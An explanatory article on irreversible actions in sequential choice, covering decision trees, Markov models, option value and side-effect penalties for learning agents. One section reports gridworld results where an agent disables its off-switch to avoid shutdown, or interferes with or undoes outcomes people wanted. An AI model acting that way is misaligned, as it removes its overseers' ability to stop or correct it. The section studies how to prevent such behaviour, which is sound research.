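# Irreversible actions under uncertainty in sequential choice

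## Choosing in sequence when the outcome and the state are uncertain

Sequential decision theory is the study of agents who make several choices over time while uncertain what those choices will do. An agent can be a person, a firm, a government, a computer program, or anything else that chooses. Philosophers and economists use the theory to ask what a rational agent should prefer, operations researchers to plan production or the treatment of patients, and computer scientists to write programs that learn how to act. All of them have to deal with irreversible actions, which make some earlier state or option impossible, or prohibitively difficult or expensive, to recover.

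In a one-off choice, the agent picks an option and an outcome follows. In a sequence, each action can also affect later choices in three ways. It can change which options remain, as when a town demolishes its old railway station and can no longer restore it. It can change the state in which later actions take effect. A fishing fleet that takes a huge catch this year can send out the same boats next year, but there will be fewer fish in the sea. An action can also affect what the agent observes next, since a doctor who doesn't order a scan won't see its result. *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Büyüktahtakın, 2026) describes this process as alternating decisions and observations, where each decision may depend only on what the agent has seen so far.

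Some outcomes in a sequence of choices are unrecoverable, meaning that no later choice can make up for the loss. Should a decision procedure treat these outcomes differently from other bad ones, and if so, how? Perhaps it shouldn't, because a permanent loss is just a large loss that the agent should weigh by its probability like any other. Judging that answer requires some standard tools.

### A decision tree with a fatal branch

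A decision tree is a diagram of everything that might happen. It branches at decision nodes, where the agent chooses, and at chance nodes, where events outside the agent's control determine what happens next. Every path ends in an outcome. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, takes his main example from Homer. Sailors can pass close to the Sirens' island and get home early, or go round it and get home late. The early sailors did not know that the Sirens' singing keeps its hearers on the island until they die. The sorceress Circe warns Odysseus of this and tells him that wax in the ears will keep the singing out.

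This version of that tree uses made-up numbers. In the myth, no sailor before Odysseus heard the song and got away. Here the chance of succumbing is only 5 percent, so that the sailor has something to weigh.

- Avoid the island: arrive late, utility 7.
- Sail near it, and then choose between:
  - wax in the ears: arrive early without hearing the song, utility 9;
  - open ears: a 95 percent chance of arriving early and having heard the song, utility 10, and a 5 percent chance of dying on the island, utility −100.

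Utility is a number for how desirable an outcome is to the agent. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with their probabilities as weights:

$$EU = p_1u_1 + p_2u_2 + \dots + p_nu_n$$

The numbers represent which gambles the agent would accept, so they are not arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Amsterdam least and Bangkok in between. Suppose she is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. Likewise, a sailor with the utilities above, including −100 for death, is indifferent between wax for certain and open ears with a 1 in 110 chance of dying.

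Backward induction solves the tree from its ends towards its root. Open ears are worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5. Wax is worth 9, so a sailor near the island should use wax, which makes the "sail near" branch worth 9. Going round is worth 7, so at the start he should sail near. If he throws the wax overboard before choosing, the island is unchanged, but open ears are his only option there, so sailing near is worth only 4.5 and he should go round.

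The method has two weak points that matter for irreversible steps. First, it covers only the branches somebody has drawn. In the early sailors' tree, the direct route ends in "early", so they compare 10 with 7 and take that route. Their arithmetic is correct, but they die. Hammond concludes more generally that an agent can be perfectly rational within its model and still choose disaster if the model leaves out significant possibilities.

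The other is that backward induction needs a forecast of the agent's own later choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same myth, with Ulysses (Odysseus) deciding whether to have his crew tie him to the mast. A "naïve" chooser assumes he can follow any path through the decision tree, so he sails unbound, intending to continue home. A "sophisticated" chooser predicts that he will want to stay once he hears the Sirens, so he chooses the mast. Some philosophers defend a third, "resolute" approach, in which the agent sticks to the plan that looked best at the outset. The encyclopedia casts doubt on this approach because, if the later node is a real choice, the agent would be choosing against his own preferences. Ulysses is better off for deliberately giving up an option, so having fewer options is not in itself a loss.

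If the chance of death with open ears falls to 0.5 percent, the expected utility of leaving them open rises to 9.45, which is higher than that of using wax. If death counts for −10,000 instead of −100, the sailor should use wax when the risk of death is above roughly 1 in 10,000 and leave his ears open when it is lower. The permanence of death affects the calculation only through the size of the negative utility assigned to it. Economists and policy analysts ordinarily handle catastrophic risks this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Critics, especially in climate policy, want something closer to a precautionary principle, under which decision-makers err on the side of caution even if that somewhat lowers expected utility.

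### States, policies and discounting

Trees get big fast. With two actions and two possible results at every step, ten steps give more than a million paths. Many of those paths leave the agent in the same position, though, and a Markov decision process (MDP) saves work by merging them. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define an MDP by four things:

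- a set of states, each a complete description of the agent's situation;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a reward function $R(s,a)$, the immediate payoff the agent can expect from that action in that state.

Under the Markov property, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The modeller must therefore include in the state whatever still matters about the past, including the fact that the old station is gone. Büyüktahtakın also lets the set of feasible actions vary with the state, so a lost option is an action missing from that set.

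A policy is a rule that specifies what to do after every possible history of actions and observations. In an MDP, the agent can do just as well with a simpler rule that depends only on the current state and, if there is a deadline, the time left.

To compare policies one has to add up rewards over time. The usual device for an agent with no fixed deadline is a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the discounted sum equals the total reward the agent should expect if the process had a probability of $1-\gamma$ of stopping at each step. The best achievable value $V^*(s)$ of a state then satisfies the Bellman equation,

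$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s') \Big]$$

which is backward induction again: the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of wherever the agent lands, under the best available action.

A machine is either working or broken. While it works, its owner can run it slowly for a reward of 1 per step, or fast for a reward of 2 per step with a 10 percent chance of breaking it during each step. A broken machine earns nothing and stays broken. Running slowly forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. Running fast until the machine breaks is worth $2/(1-0.9\gamma)$.

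| Discount factor | Always slow | Always fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 18.3 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the owner should run the machine hard until it breaks, but with a factor of 0.99 that would be a terrible mistake. The best choice changes at 10/11, or about 0.91, even though the machine and the way it breaks stay the same.

A deadline has a similar effect. If the owner does not discount but retires after a known number of steps, the best policy is to run slowly until seven steps remain and fast after that, because too little future is left to protect. Kaelbling and colleagues observe more generally that an agent's best choice on its last step is usually very different from its best choice with a long life ahead. So how bad a permanent loss is depends on how much of the future counts.

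### When the agent cannot see the state

An agent in an MDP may be unsure what its actions will do, but it always knows the current state. This is often unrealistic. A doctor, for example, sees symptoms and test results and has to infer the disease. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent receives only signals about the state. The model adds to the four parts above a set of possible observations and a function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

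The agent then works with a belief state, the probabilities it assigns to the possible states given everything it has done and seen. After each action and observation it revises them by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum is the probability of being in $s'$ before the new observation. The agent multiplies it by how likely the observation would be in $s'$, and the denominator makes the results add up to 1.

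In the standard small example, from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the door with the reward earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door carries a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and indicates the correct side 85 percent of the time.

Suppose the agent starts at 50:50 and hears the tiger on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the sum in the formula returns the old belief of 0.5 for each side. The weight for "left" is 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425, and the weight for "right" is 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. Dividing the weight for "left" by their total, 0.5, gives a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left.

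That sounds fairly confident, but opening the right-hand door now has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. It is better to pay 1 and listen again. A second "left" raises the belief to about 0.97 and the expected reward of opening to about +6.7. For an agent that starts at 50:50 and faces the problem indefinitely, with discounting, the best policy turns out to be to listen until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other. If listening is only 65 percent accurate, the required lead rises to five. (When the step in question is irreversible, economists call the gain from expecting to learn before a later decision, given that one does not take the step now, quasi-option value.)

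The belief state contains all the information in the agent's history that is relevant to the current state. A POMDP is therefore an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs, and the Bellman equation still applies, although the computation is much harder. The framework has no separate category of information-gathering actions. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that, in general, every action both changes the world and gives the agent information about it. For example, a robot that drives into a wall learns that the corridor is a dead end.

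In the tiger problem, the game resets after the agent opens a door. The tiger is placed behind a door at random, and the agent again considers both doors equally likely to hide it. Opening the tiger's door carries a severe penalty of −100, but the agent can recover because play continues. If the tiger could end the game, an accurate penalty would also have to include the rewards the agent would have earned in later rounds. If the penalty stayed at −100, the agent would open doors too soon.

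### Regret

So far the agent has known the probabilities, even when it did not know the state. A learning agent doesn't, and has to discover them by acting. The usual measure of how well it does is regret, its shortfall against a reference policy, often the policy that would have been best had the agent known everything from the start. Over $n$ steps,

$$\text{Regret}_n = (\text{expected total reward of the reference policy}) - (\text{expected total reward of the agent})$$

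Some regret is unavoidable, since an agent has to try inferior options to learn that they are inferior. Theorists usually ask for sublinear regret, which means that the average shortfall per step goes to zero as the number of steps grows. The total may still increase without limit. If the total is the square root of $n$ after $n$ steps, the agent is 100 units behind after 10,000 steps and 1,000 behind after a million, but the average shortfall has dropped from 0.01 per step to 0.001.

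This standard is sensible where mistakes are repeatable, as with slot machines that pay out at the same odds tomorrow whatever the player does today. But if the owner of the machine that can break does not know about the risk and breaks it by trying the fast setting, the owner earns nothing from then on, whereas always running it slowly would have kept earning 1 per step. The average shortfall then climbs towards 1, and nothing the owner has learned can reduce it, because the broken machine is a trap. Learning theorists use this term for a state whose long-run value is permanently lower than what the agent could have had before entering it.

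## What it means for an action to be irreversible

In one sense, every loss and every choice is irreversible, because time runs one way. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working will never get the afternoon back. The American legal scholar Sunstein (2008) starts from this problem in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. If an act is described narrowly enough, as exactly what happens at that moment, nothing can reverse it, whether it is a holiday in Greece or the building of a road. But American federal agencies must report any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a project would involve, and nobody expects them to list every hour that passes, so the word needs a narrower definition.

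### Flexibility and irreplaceability

Sunstein distinguishes two ideas of irreversibility. One comes from environmental economics and concerns flexibility. Suppose a government can either preserve an ancient redwood forest or let a company clear it, and doesn't yet know how much people will value the forest in thirty years. If it preserves the forest, it can still clear it later, but it can't undo the clearing if it learns that the forest was worth keeping. It should therefore be willing to pay something to keep the choice open, and some versions of the precautionary principle rest on this reasoning. Economists who think this way count any unrecoverable expenditure as irreversible, such as the cost of an advertising campaign.

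The other idea comes from environmental ethics and concerns things that nothing can replace. People who mourn an extinct species of tiger mourn the loss of something unique that no sum of money could replace, not the loss of future options. The claim is only that treating such a loss as one more cost misdescribes it, not that the tiger is infinitely valuable. Parents don't take every possible precaution to protect their children, yet nobody concludes that money could replace a child.

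In Sunstein's view, climate change fits the flexibility conception best, because some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries while the extent of the damage is still uncertain. Extinction fits the irreplaceability conception.

An action can be irreversible in one of these senses but not the other. When an advertising campaign flops, the company has lost flexibility, but other money can replace what it spent. If engineers divert a wild river and later build an artificial channel that looks and flows the same, anglers and canoeists regain all their options, so the change has been undone in terms of flexibility. But someone who valued the river for its origin and history has only a replica, and their loss is permanent. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) adds that outsiders may never know whether a repair was enough.

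Sunstein concedes that irreplaceability does not point to any particular policy. It is also hard to put into a formula, and the usual formal definitions of irreversibility all concern flexibility.

### Three formal definitions

The simplest definition is about later choices. Let $d_1$ be the government's decision about the forest today and $d_2$ its decision in thirty years, with 1 for a cleared forest and 0 for a preserved one. Clearing is irreversible because the decisions must satisfy

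$$d_2 \ge d_1$$

The government can later choose 0 or 1 if $d_1 = 0$, but only 1 if $d_1 = 1$. More generally, an action is irreversible compared with an alternative if the options it leaves are a strict subset of those the alternative leaves. This definition is simple, but it often can't rank two actions. Clearing the forest and damming a river each remove options that the other keeps, so neither set of remaining options contains the other.

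A different definition asks whether the agent can get back to an earlier state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. If $\gamma_r = 1$, the formula gives the highest probability of ever reaching $y$ from $x$ under any policy. An action is strictly irreversible if the agent has zero probability of returning to the state it just left, whatever policy it follows. If $\gamma_r = 0.99$, slower returns score lower, so a state ten steps away scores about 0.90 and a state a hundred steps away about 0.37.

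If the description of a state includes the date, no state ever recurs and every action is irreversible, which is Sunstein's puzzle again. The modeller has to decide which features of the world to include in the state.

The remaining definition is based on the cost of returning to the earlier state. Let $C(x;y)$ be the lowest expected cost of getting from $x$ to $y$, which is infinite if there is no way to get there. An action is irreversible for practical purposes if the cost of returning exceeds some limit. Sunstein thinks this is usually the right way to define irreversibility, since people can restore even a lost forest with enough money and time. Discounted reachability accounts only for the time. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it treats a state one step away as easy to reach even if that step would be ruinously costly.

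### The agent's means, horizon and goals

If we count the cost of reversing an action, the same action can be irreversible for one agent and not for another. Take the machine that earns nothing once it breaks, and suppose its owner can now repair it for 50. An owner with a discount factor of 0.99 values a working machine at 100, and so pays for the repair. An owner with a discount factor of 0.9 values it at about 10, and so never repairs it.

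Means matter as well. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, study AI agents that use software tools, and set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must already have the authority to put it back, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Their scale has five classes:

| Class | The way back | Example |
|---|---|---|
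| No effect | None needed | Reading a file |
| Restorable | The agent can put back the recorded state itself | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| Compensable | A further action gives an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Booking a ticket that one can cancel for a fee |
| Hard to recover | Needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing access rights |
| Irreversible | None | Sending a secret to outsiders |

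Sorting actions into these classes is difficult. Closing a tab, for example, has no single class, because the result depends on the browser. In one experiment, text a user had typed into a simple form without saving came back when the experimenters reopened the closed tab in Chromium or Firefox, but not in Safari. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI, only 75 matched the original label. Many of the differences were about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might have been watching.

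Waghmare and Sufi also found that even when an agent can return to an earlier state, doing so can destroy newer work. If a colleague had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the agent's saved copy erased the colleague's edits in every test.

Goals come in because people rarely want an entire earlier state back. They want to be able to do some particular thing. A state from which no policy can reach a given goal is a dead end for that goal, and it may be a perfectly good place to be for someone with a different one. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, consider users who change their instructions while an AI agent is working. A payment that has already gone through is harmless until the user decides to buy something else. After that, if nothing can reverse the payment or make up for it, no amount of clever planning will satisfy the new instructions in full. (Their proof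 of this follows directly from how they define an irreversible action.)

### Harm, uncertainty and inaction

An action can meet any of these definitions without causing harm. Sunstein gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth, which is irreversible but doesn't call for a special policy. A large loss can also be reversible, as when a flood destroys every bridge in a region but the bridges can be rebuilt. Permanence makes a bad outcome worse because it lasts longer, but it doesn't make an outcome bad. Sunstein's earlier article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) therefore treats irreversibility and catastrophe as separate grounds for caution. It recommends that regulators pay to keep the option of preventing irreversible harms later when the size and likelihood of those harms are unknown, and that they guard against the worst case when harms could be catastrophic.

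Irreversibility is also distinct from uncertainty. Someone who burns a letter knows what will happen but can't undo it, while someone who bets a penny on a coin toss doesn't know the outcome but can win a lost penny back later. Deciding whether to clear the forest is difficult because clearing it is permanent and the forest's future value is unknown.

Doing nothing can be irreversible too. Sunstein describes American courts that were inclined to halt projects whenever someone alleged environmental damage, but made an exception where halting would do irreparable damage. If loggers cannot use a road to remove diseased trees, the infection may spread through the forest. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions means buying equipment whose cost nobody can recover, while waiting adds gases to the atmosphere that are hard to remove. The presence of an irreversible step therefore doesn't settle the choice,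 because the alternatives often contain one as well. Applying the formal definitions fairly requires treating waiting as an action and asking which later options it removes.

Some irreversible changes are good. A child who learns to read can't go back to seeing only shapes on a page, and few would want to. People also give up flexibility on purpose, as when Ulysses has himself tied to the mast or a country adopts a constitution that binds later governments.

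### Measuring lost reversibility

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Researchers in this field have tried to express reversibility as a number that such a program can use to avoid side effects. A designer who rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room may forget to mention the vase in its path, and no designer can list everything the robot should leave alone. A general penalty for lost reversibility might protect most of those things.

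Krakovna and colleagues give the agent the reward

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state has moved from that baseline, and $\beta$ sets how much this matters. The obvious choice for $d$ is $1 - R(s_t;s'_t)$, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. Unfortunately it breaks down whenever the task itself requires something irreversible. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, use the example of an omelette. Breaking one egg already puts the agent at the maximum penalty, so setting the kitchen on fire would cost it nothing extra.

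Relative reachability, the remedy in the 2018 paper, looks at every state the agent might want to reach:

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z}\max\big(0,\;R(b;z)-R(x;z)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the agent's current state, $b$ is the baseline state and $n$ is the number of states. For each state $z$, the formula takes the drop in reachability compared with the baseline, counts improvements as zero, and averages over all states. The researchers tested it in gridworlds, small simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In one of them, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right. The agent can push it back from there but ends up on the other side of the box, so it can't return to the exact starting state by either route. The simple penalty is therefore the same for both,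 and an agent using it takes the shorter one. With relative reachability, the agent takes the longer route, because a box in the corner makes many more states unreachable.

A remaining weakness is that the measure can penalize further damage less and less. Suppose a room holds three vases that nobody can mend. Ignoring everything else, there are eight possible states, one for each combination of broken and intact vases, and all eight are reachable while the vases are whole. Breaking one vase leaves four reachable states, a penalty of 1/2. Breaking all three leaves one state, a penalty of 7/8. The penalty grows with the damage, but each further vase adds half as much as the one before, and the tenth in a larger collection would add about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people care about them, which might help, but the designer would still need a way to determine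 the weights.

Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, R_2, \dots$ in addition to its task. $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the most discounted reward the agent could expect under goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. The penalty for an action is

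$$P(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

and the agent maximises, in place of the task reward $R$ alone,

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{P(s,a)}{K(s)}$$

The scale $K(s)$ is typically the sum of the $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is. The auxiliary goals don't need to be sensible. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, and in a gridworld like the one with the box, five were enough to keep the agent from wedging a crate in the corner. They argue that this works because an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many others.

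The attainable-utility penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. In one gridworld, the agent is shut down after two steps unless it first disables an off-switch. Disabling the switch makes almost every goal easier to reach. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it does not penalize this, and the agent disables the switch. An attainable-utility agent that can predict several steps ahead leaves the switch alone, but a version without that foresight disables it. In a simplified case with one auxiliary goal and a discount factor of 0.996, comparing one step ahead gives a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch, whereas a comparison with actually being shut down would give 250. According to Krakovna and colleagues, counting gains can also discourage changes that people want.

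Both measures need a baseline, and the choice of baseline has caused most of the trouble:

- **The starting state.** In a gridworld of a sushi restaurant, a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer who will eat it. Eating is irreversible, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to stop the customer. This is interference.
- **What would have happened had the agent never acted.** Here the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. In the baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. With most versions of the penalty, the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Researchers call this offsetting.
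- **What would have happened had the agent skipped only its last action.** This "stepwise" baseline prevents both of those failures, but it can miss delayed harm. An agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Once the door is open, a broken vase is what happens by default, so the agent has no reason to close it.

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) define an incentive to interfere exactly. A penalty or bonus creates one if an agent with no task could score better by departing from its default behaviour. They prove that their method, which rewards an agent for staying able to do possible future tasks that the default would also have left possible, avoids this incentive in environments without chance. In environments with chance, the right comparison with the default is unclear. If a visitor has a 10 percent probability of walking in and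 breaking a vase, the agent should not stop the visitor in those cases, and should not break the vase itself in the other 90 percent.

Offsetting means undoing the effect of an earlier action. Closing a door the agent opened is welcome, but putting the vase back on the belt defeats the purpose of the task. Reachability doesn't distinguish these cases. They differ because somebody wanted the vase off the belt, while nobody wanted the door open. A measure of reversibility therefore has to depend on a statement of the goal for that information, and the designers didn't trust that statement to be complete.

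Recent work still uses these ideas. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) keep the form of the attainable-utility penalty but accept any numerical score in place of the $Q$-values. They also adjust $\lambda$ as the agent acts, because the original method offers no principled way to set it.

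Other researchers have focused on undoing actions rather than penalizing them. *Learning to Undo* (2025) combines an estimate of how reversible an action is with a command that rolls the agent back. In two benchmark environments, this cut catastrophic failures and illegal actions by over 99 percent. Most of the improvement came from the rollback, and part of the estimate was harmful without it. The result is encouraging where a rollback exists, but it provides little evidence about actions that have none, and the paper leaves real-world equivalents of rollback to future research. For agents built on language models, *POLAR* (2026) computes a graded reversibility score for each action before the agent takes it. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), though, researchers have mostly studied the side effects of such agents during evaluation.

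### When the chooser changes

All of these definitions hold the agent's goals fixed while the world changes, but some choices change the goals. The philosopher Ullmann-Margalit thinks ordinary decision theory does not cover these choices. Her *Big Decisions* (2005) opens with an analogy to physics: Newton's laws work for middle-sized objects but not for atoms or galaxies, and the theory of choice likewise works for middle-sized decisions. Her earlier essay *Opting* describes big decisions as ones that transform the person who makes them. She calls making such a decision "opting" and contrasts it with conversion and drifting into a new life.

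L. A. Paul later popularised the problem as transformative choice, with becoming a parent as a central case. According to an essay from Oxford University Press (2021), she argues that there may be no satisfactory reasons to choose either way, at least under common assumptions that standard decision theory shares. A person who dreads sleepless nights may, after having a child, value being a parent so much that the nights hardly matter. This raises the question, discussed in another essay from Oxford University Press, of whether the choice should depend on the values of the person choosing or those of the people he or she might become.

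Suppose a woman now values parenthood at 3 and childlessness at 6. If she has a child, she will come to value parenthood at 9. If she doesn't, she will still value childlessness at 6. She should stay childless if she goes by her present values, but parenthood is better, by 9 to 6, if she goes by the values she would have after each choice.

One reply is to average the present and future values of each option. With equal weights, parenthood gets (3 + 9)/2 = 6 and childlessness also gets 6, so the options tie, and any change in the weights breaks the tie. Decision theory doesn't supply the weights. It also isn't obvious that a 9 on the future mother's scale is larger than a 6 on her present one, because utilities represent which gambles one person would accept at one time.

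Even a perfect forecast of what she will value would leave her with the 3 and the 9, and no rule for choosing between them. A defender of expected utility might answer that she is uncertain about what she will value and can put probabilities on it as she would on anything else, perhaps by asking other parents. This seems right as a way to forecast her values, but it would not give her that rule.

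McCoy and Ullman, in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, also question the set-up by asking whether people already have preferences when they start to decide. If the woman forms her preferences only while deliberating, she may have no settled values of 3 and 6 for parenthood to overturn. The conflict between her present and future values is then less sharp than Paul's argument needs, but she has even less to go on. Keeping her options open also helps less than it did with the forest, because by the time she uses them she may not want what she wants now.

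## The value of waiting before an irreversible step

When an irreversible step such as clearing a forest can wait, keeping the choice open has value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out how much in 1974, as did Claude Henry, and Michael Hanemann added to their work in 1989. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later spread a similar idea from finance, in which a firm that can invest now or later holds something like a financial option, a right to buy that it need not use. Fisher argued in 2000 that the two ideas were equivalent, but Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that they aren't. In *What's the Option?* (2013), Traeger puts both into one small model that makes the difference easy to see.

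### Now, later or never

A government decides in each of two periods whether a valley stays wild or becomes farmland. Farmland pays 10 per period. The wild valley pays 8 in the first period and either 0 or 22 in the second, with equal odds, depending perhaps on whether a plant that grows only there turns out to yield a useful drug. The government learns which it is between the two periods. (The numbers are made up, and there is no discounting.)

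In Traeger's notation, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two decisions, with 0 for preserving and 1 for developing. Development is irreversible, so $x_1 = 1$ forces $x_2 = 1$. The unknown is $\theta$, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the payoffs in the two periods. Developing now leaves nothing to decide later, so its value is simply

$$V(1) = u_1(1) + \mathbb{E}\,u_2(1,1,\theta) = 10 + 10 = 20$$

The value of preserving now depends on what the government thinks it can do afterwards. If it believes the choice is now or never, preserving the valley means preserving it for good:

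$$V^n(0) = u_1(0) + \mathbb{E}\,u_2(0,0,\theta) = 8 + 11 = 19$$

If it sees that it could also develop in the second period, but doesn't expect to know any more by then, it will pick whichever option is better on average:

$$V^p(0) = u_1(0) + \max_{x_2}\mathbb{E}\,u_2(0,x_2,\theta) = 8 + \max(11, 10) = 19$$

And if it expects to learn $\theta$ first, it can preserve the valley when that pays 22 and develop it when preserving would pay nothing:

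$$V^l(0) = u_1(0) + \mathbb{E}\max_{x_2} u_2(0,x_2,\theta) = 8 + \tfrac12(22) + \tfrac12(10) = 24$$

The last two formulas differ only in the order of $\max$ and $\mathbb{E}$. To value choosing after learning, we take the best option in each case and then average. The result is at least as high as the value of choosing before learning, where we average each option over the cases first and then take the best.

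### Two option values and two rules

Traeger defines four quantities from these values. Net present value (NPV) is what an ordinary cost-benefit analysis computes:

$$NPV = V(1) - V^n(0) = 20 - 19 = 1$$

It is positive, so the ordinary rule says to develop. Quasi-option value (QOV), the idea of Arrow, Fisher, Henry and Hanemann, is the gain from expecting to learn, given that one waits:

$$QOV = V^l(0) - V^p(0) = 24 - 19 = 5$$

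Traeger's "simple option value" (SOV) is the gain from being able to develop later at all, without any learning:

$$SOV = V^p(0) - V^n(0) = 19 - 19 = 0$$

The Dixit-Pindyck option value (DPOV) compares the best plan open to a government that can wait and learn with the best plan open to one that must decide now or never:

$$DPOV = \max\{V(1), V^l(0)\} - \max\{V(1), V^n(0)\} = 24 - 20 = 4$$

Waiting beats developing by $V^l(0) - V(1)$. Adding and subtracting $V^n(0)$ turns this into $QOV + SOV - NPV$, which gives the decision rule: develop now only if

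$$NPV > QOV + SOV$$

In the valley, 1 is less than 5, so the government should wait, although the ordinary rule told it to develop.

The Dixit-Pindyck rule leads to the same decision in a different way. If the DPOV is positive, the decision-maker waits. If it is zero, the NPV determines whether to develop now or drop the project for good. In the table, only one number changes at a time.

| Change to the example | NPV | QOV | SOV | DPOV | Best choice |
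|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | Wait |
| Preserving pays 3 in the first period, not 8 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | Develop now |
| The good outcome pays 16, not 22 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Wait |
| The bad outcome pays 12, not 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never develop |

The third row shows why the rule includes the simple option value. The NPV of 4 exceeds the quasi-option value of 3, so a government that compared only those two would develop. But even without learning anything, it could do better by developing in the second period than by preserving the valley for good, and that adds 2 to the value of waiting. In the last row the government is still uncertain, but information has no value because nothing it could learn would change its decision.

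Traeger thinks the Dixit-Pindyck value is the more convenient decision rule, while the other two values give the decision-maker more information about the trade-off. One of his examples shows how discounting affects the decision to wait. A project costs 1 and will turn out to be worth either 4 or nothing, with equal odds, so its NPV is 1. Postponing it multiplies both costs and benefits by a discount factor $\beta$. The simple option value is then $\beta$ and the quasi-option value is $\beta/2$, and waiting is right if $\beta$ is above 2/3.

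Terminology is inconsistent outside Traeger's paper. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a cost-benefit handbook, defines quasi-option value as the expected value of waiting minus the better of the two immediate commitments. In the valley, this is 24 − 20 = 4, which is Traeger's Dixit-Pindyck value. Environmental economists also use an older term, "option value", for the difference between what people would pay in advance for an uncertain benefit and the benefit they should expect on average. This difference depends on how people feel about risk and can be negative. Quasi-option value doesn't require a dislike of risk, and the government in the valley cares only about the average.

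This calculation gives irreversible loss no special weight. Backward induction produces the figure of 24 once the decision tree includes the branch "preserve, find out, then choose". The ordinary rule goes wrong because it leaves that branch out. Quasi-option value is therefore not an extra benefit of the wild valley to be added to its timber and scenery. According to the OECD chapter, economists often mistakenly treat it as one, when it is really a reminder to decide rationally.

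### What waiting needs in order to pay

Waiting is valuable in the valley because development is permanent, the future is uncertain, and the government will learn something in time. Varying how permanent development is and how much the government learns shows how much each condition matters.

The argument for waiting also applies when development can be reversed, provided that reversing it is expensive enough. Suppose the government could restore a developed valley at a cost of $c$. If preservation turned out to be worth 22, it would restore the valley as long as $c$ was below 12. Developing now would then be worth 26 − $c$/2. If restoration is free, the government should develop at once, because it gets the 10 now and loses nothing later. Waiting, which is worth 24, is better only when restoration costs more than 4.

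Suppose development is permanent again, but the study of the plant is imperfect and gives the right answer with probability $q$. If the government follows the result, waiting is worth 13 + 11$q$. That is 24 for a perfect study, as before, but only 19.6 for a study that is right 60 percent of the time, less than the 20 from developing now. The study has to be right about 64 percent of the time for waiting to make sense. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing when the ignorance can't be resolved.

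The model also assumes that information arrives while the government does nothing. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows that the case for caution can disappear when only an irreversible commitment produces the information, as may happen with the release of genetically modified organisms.

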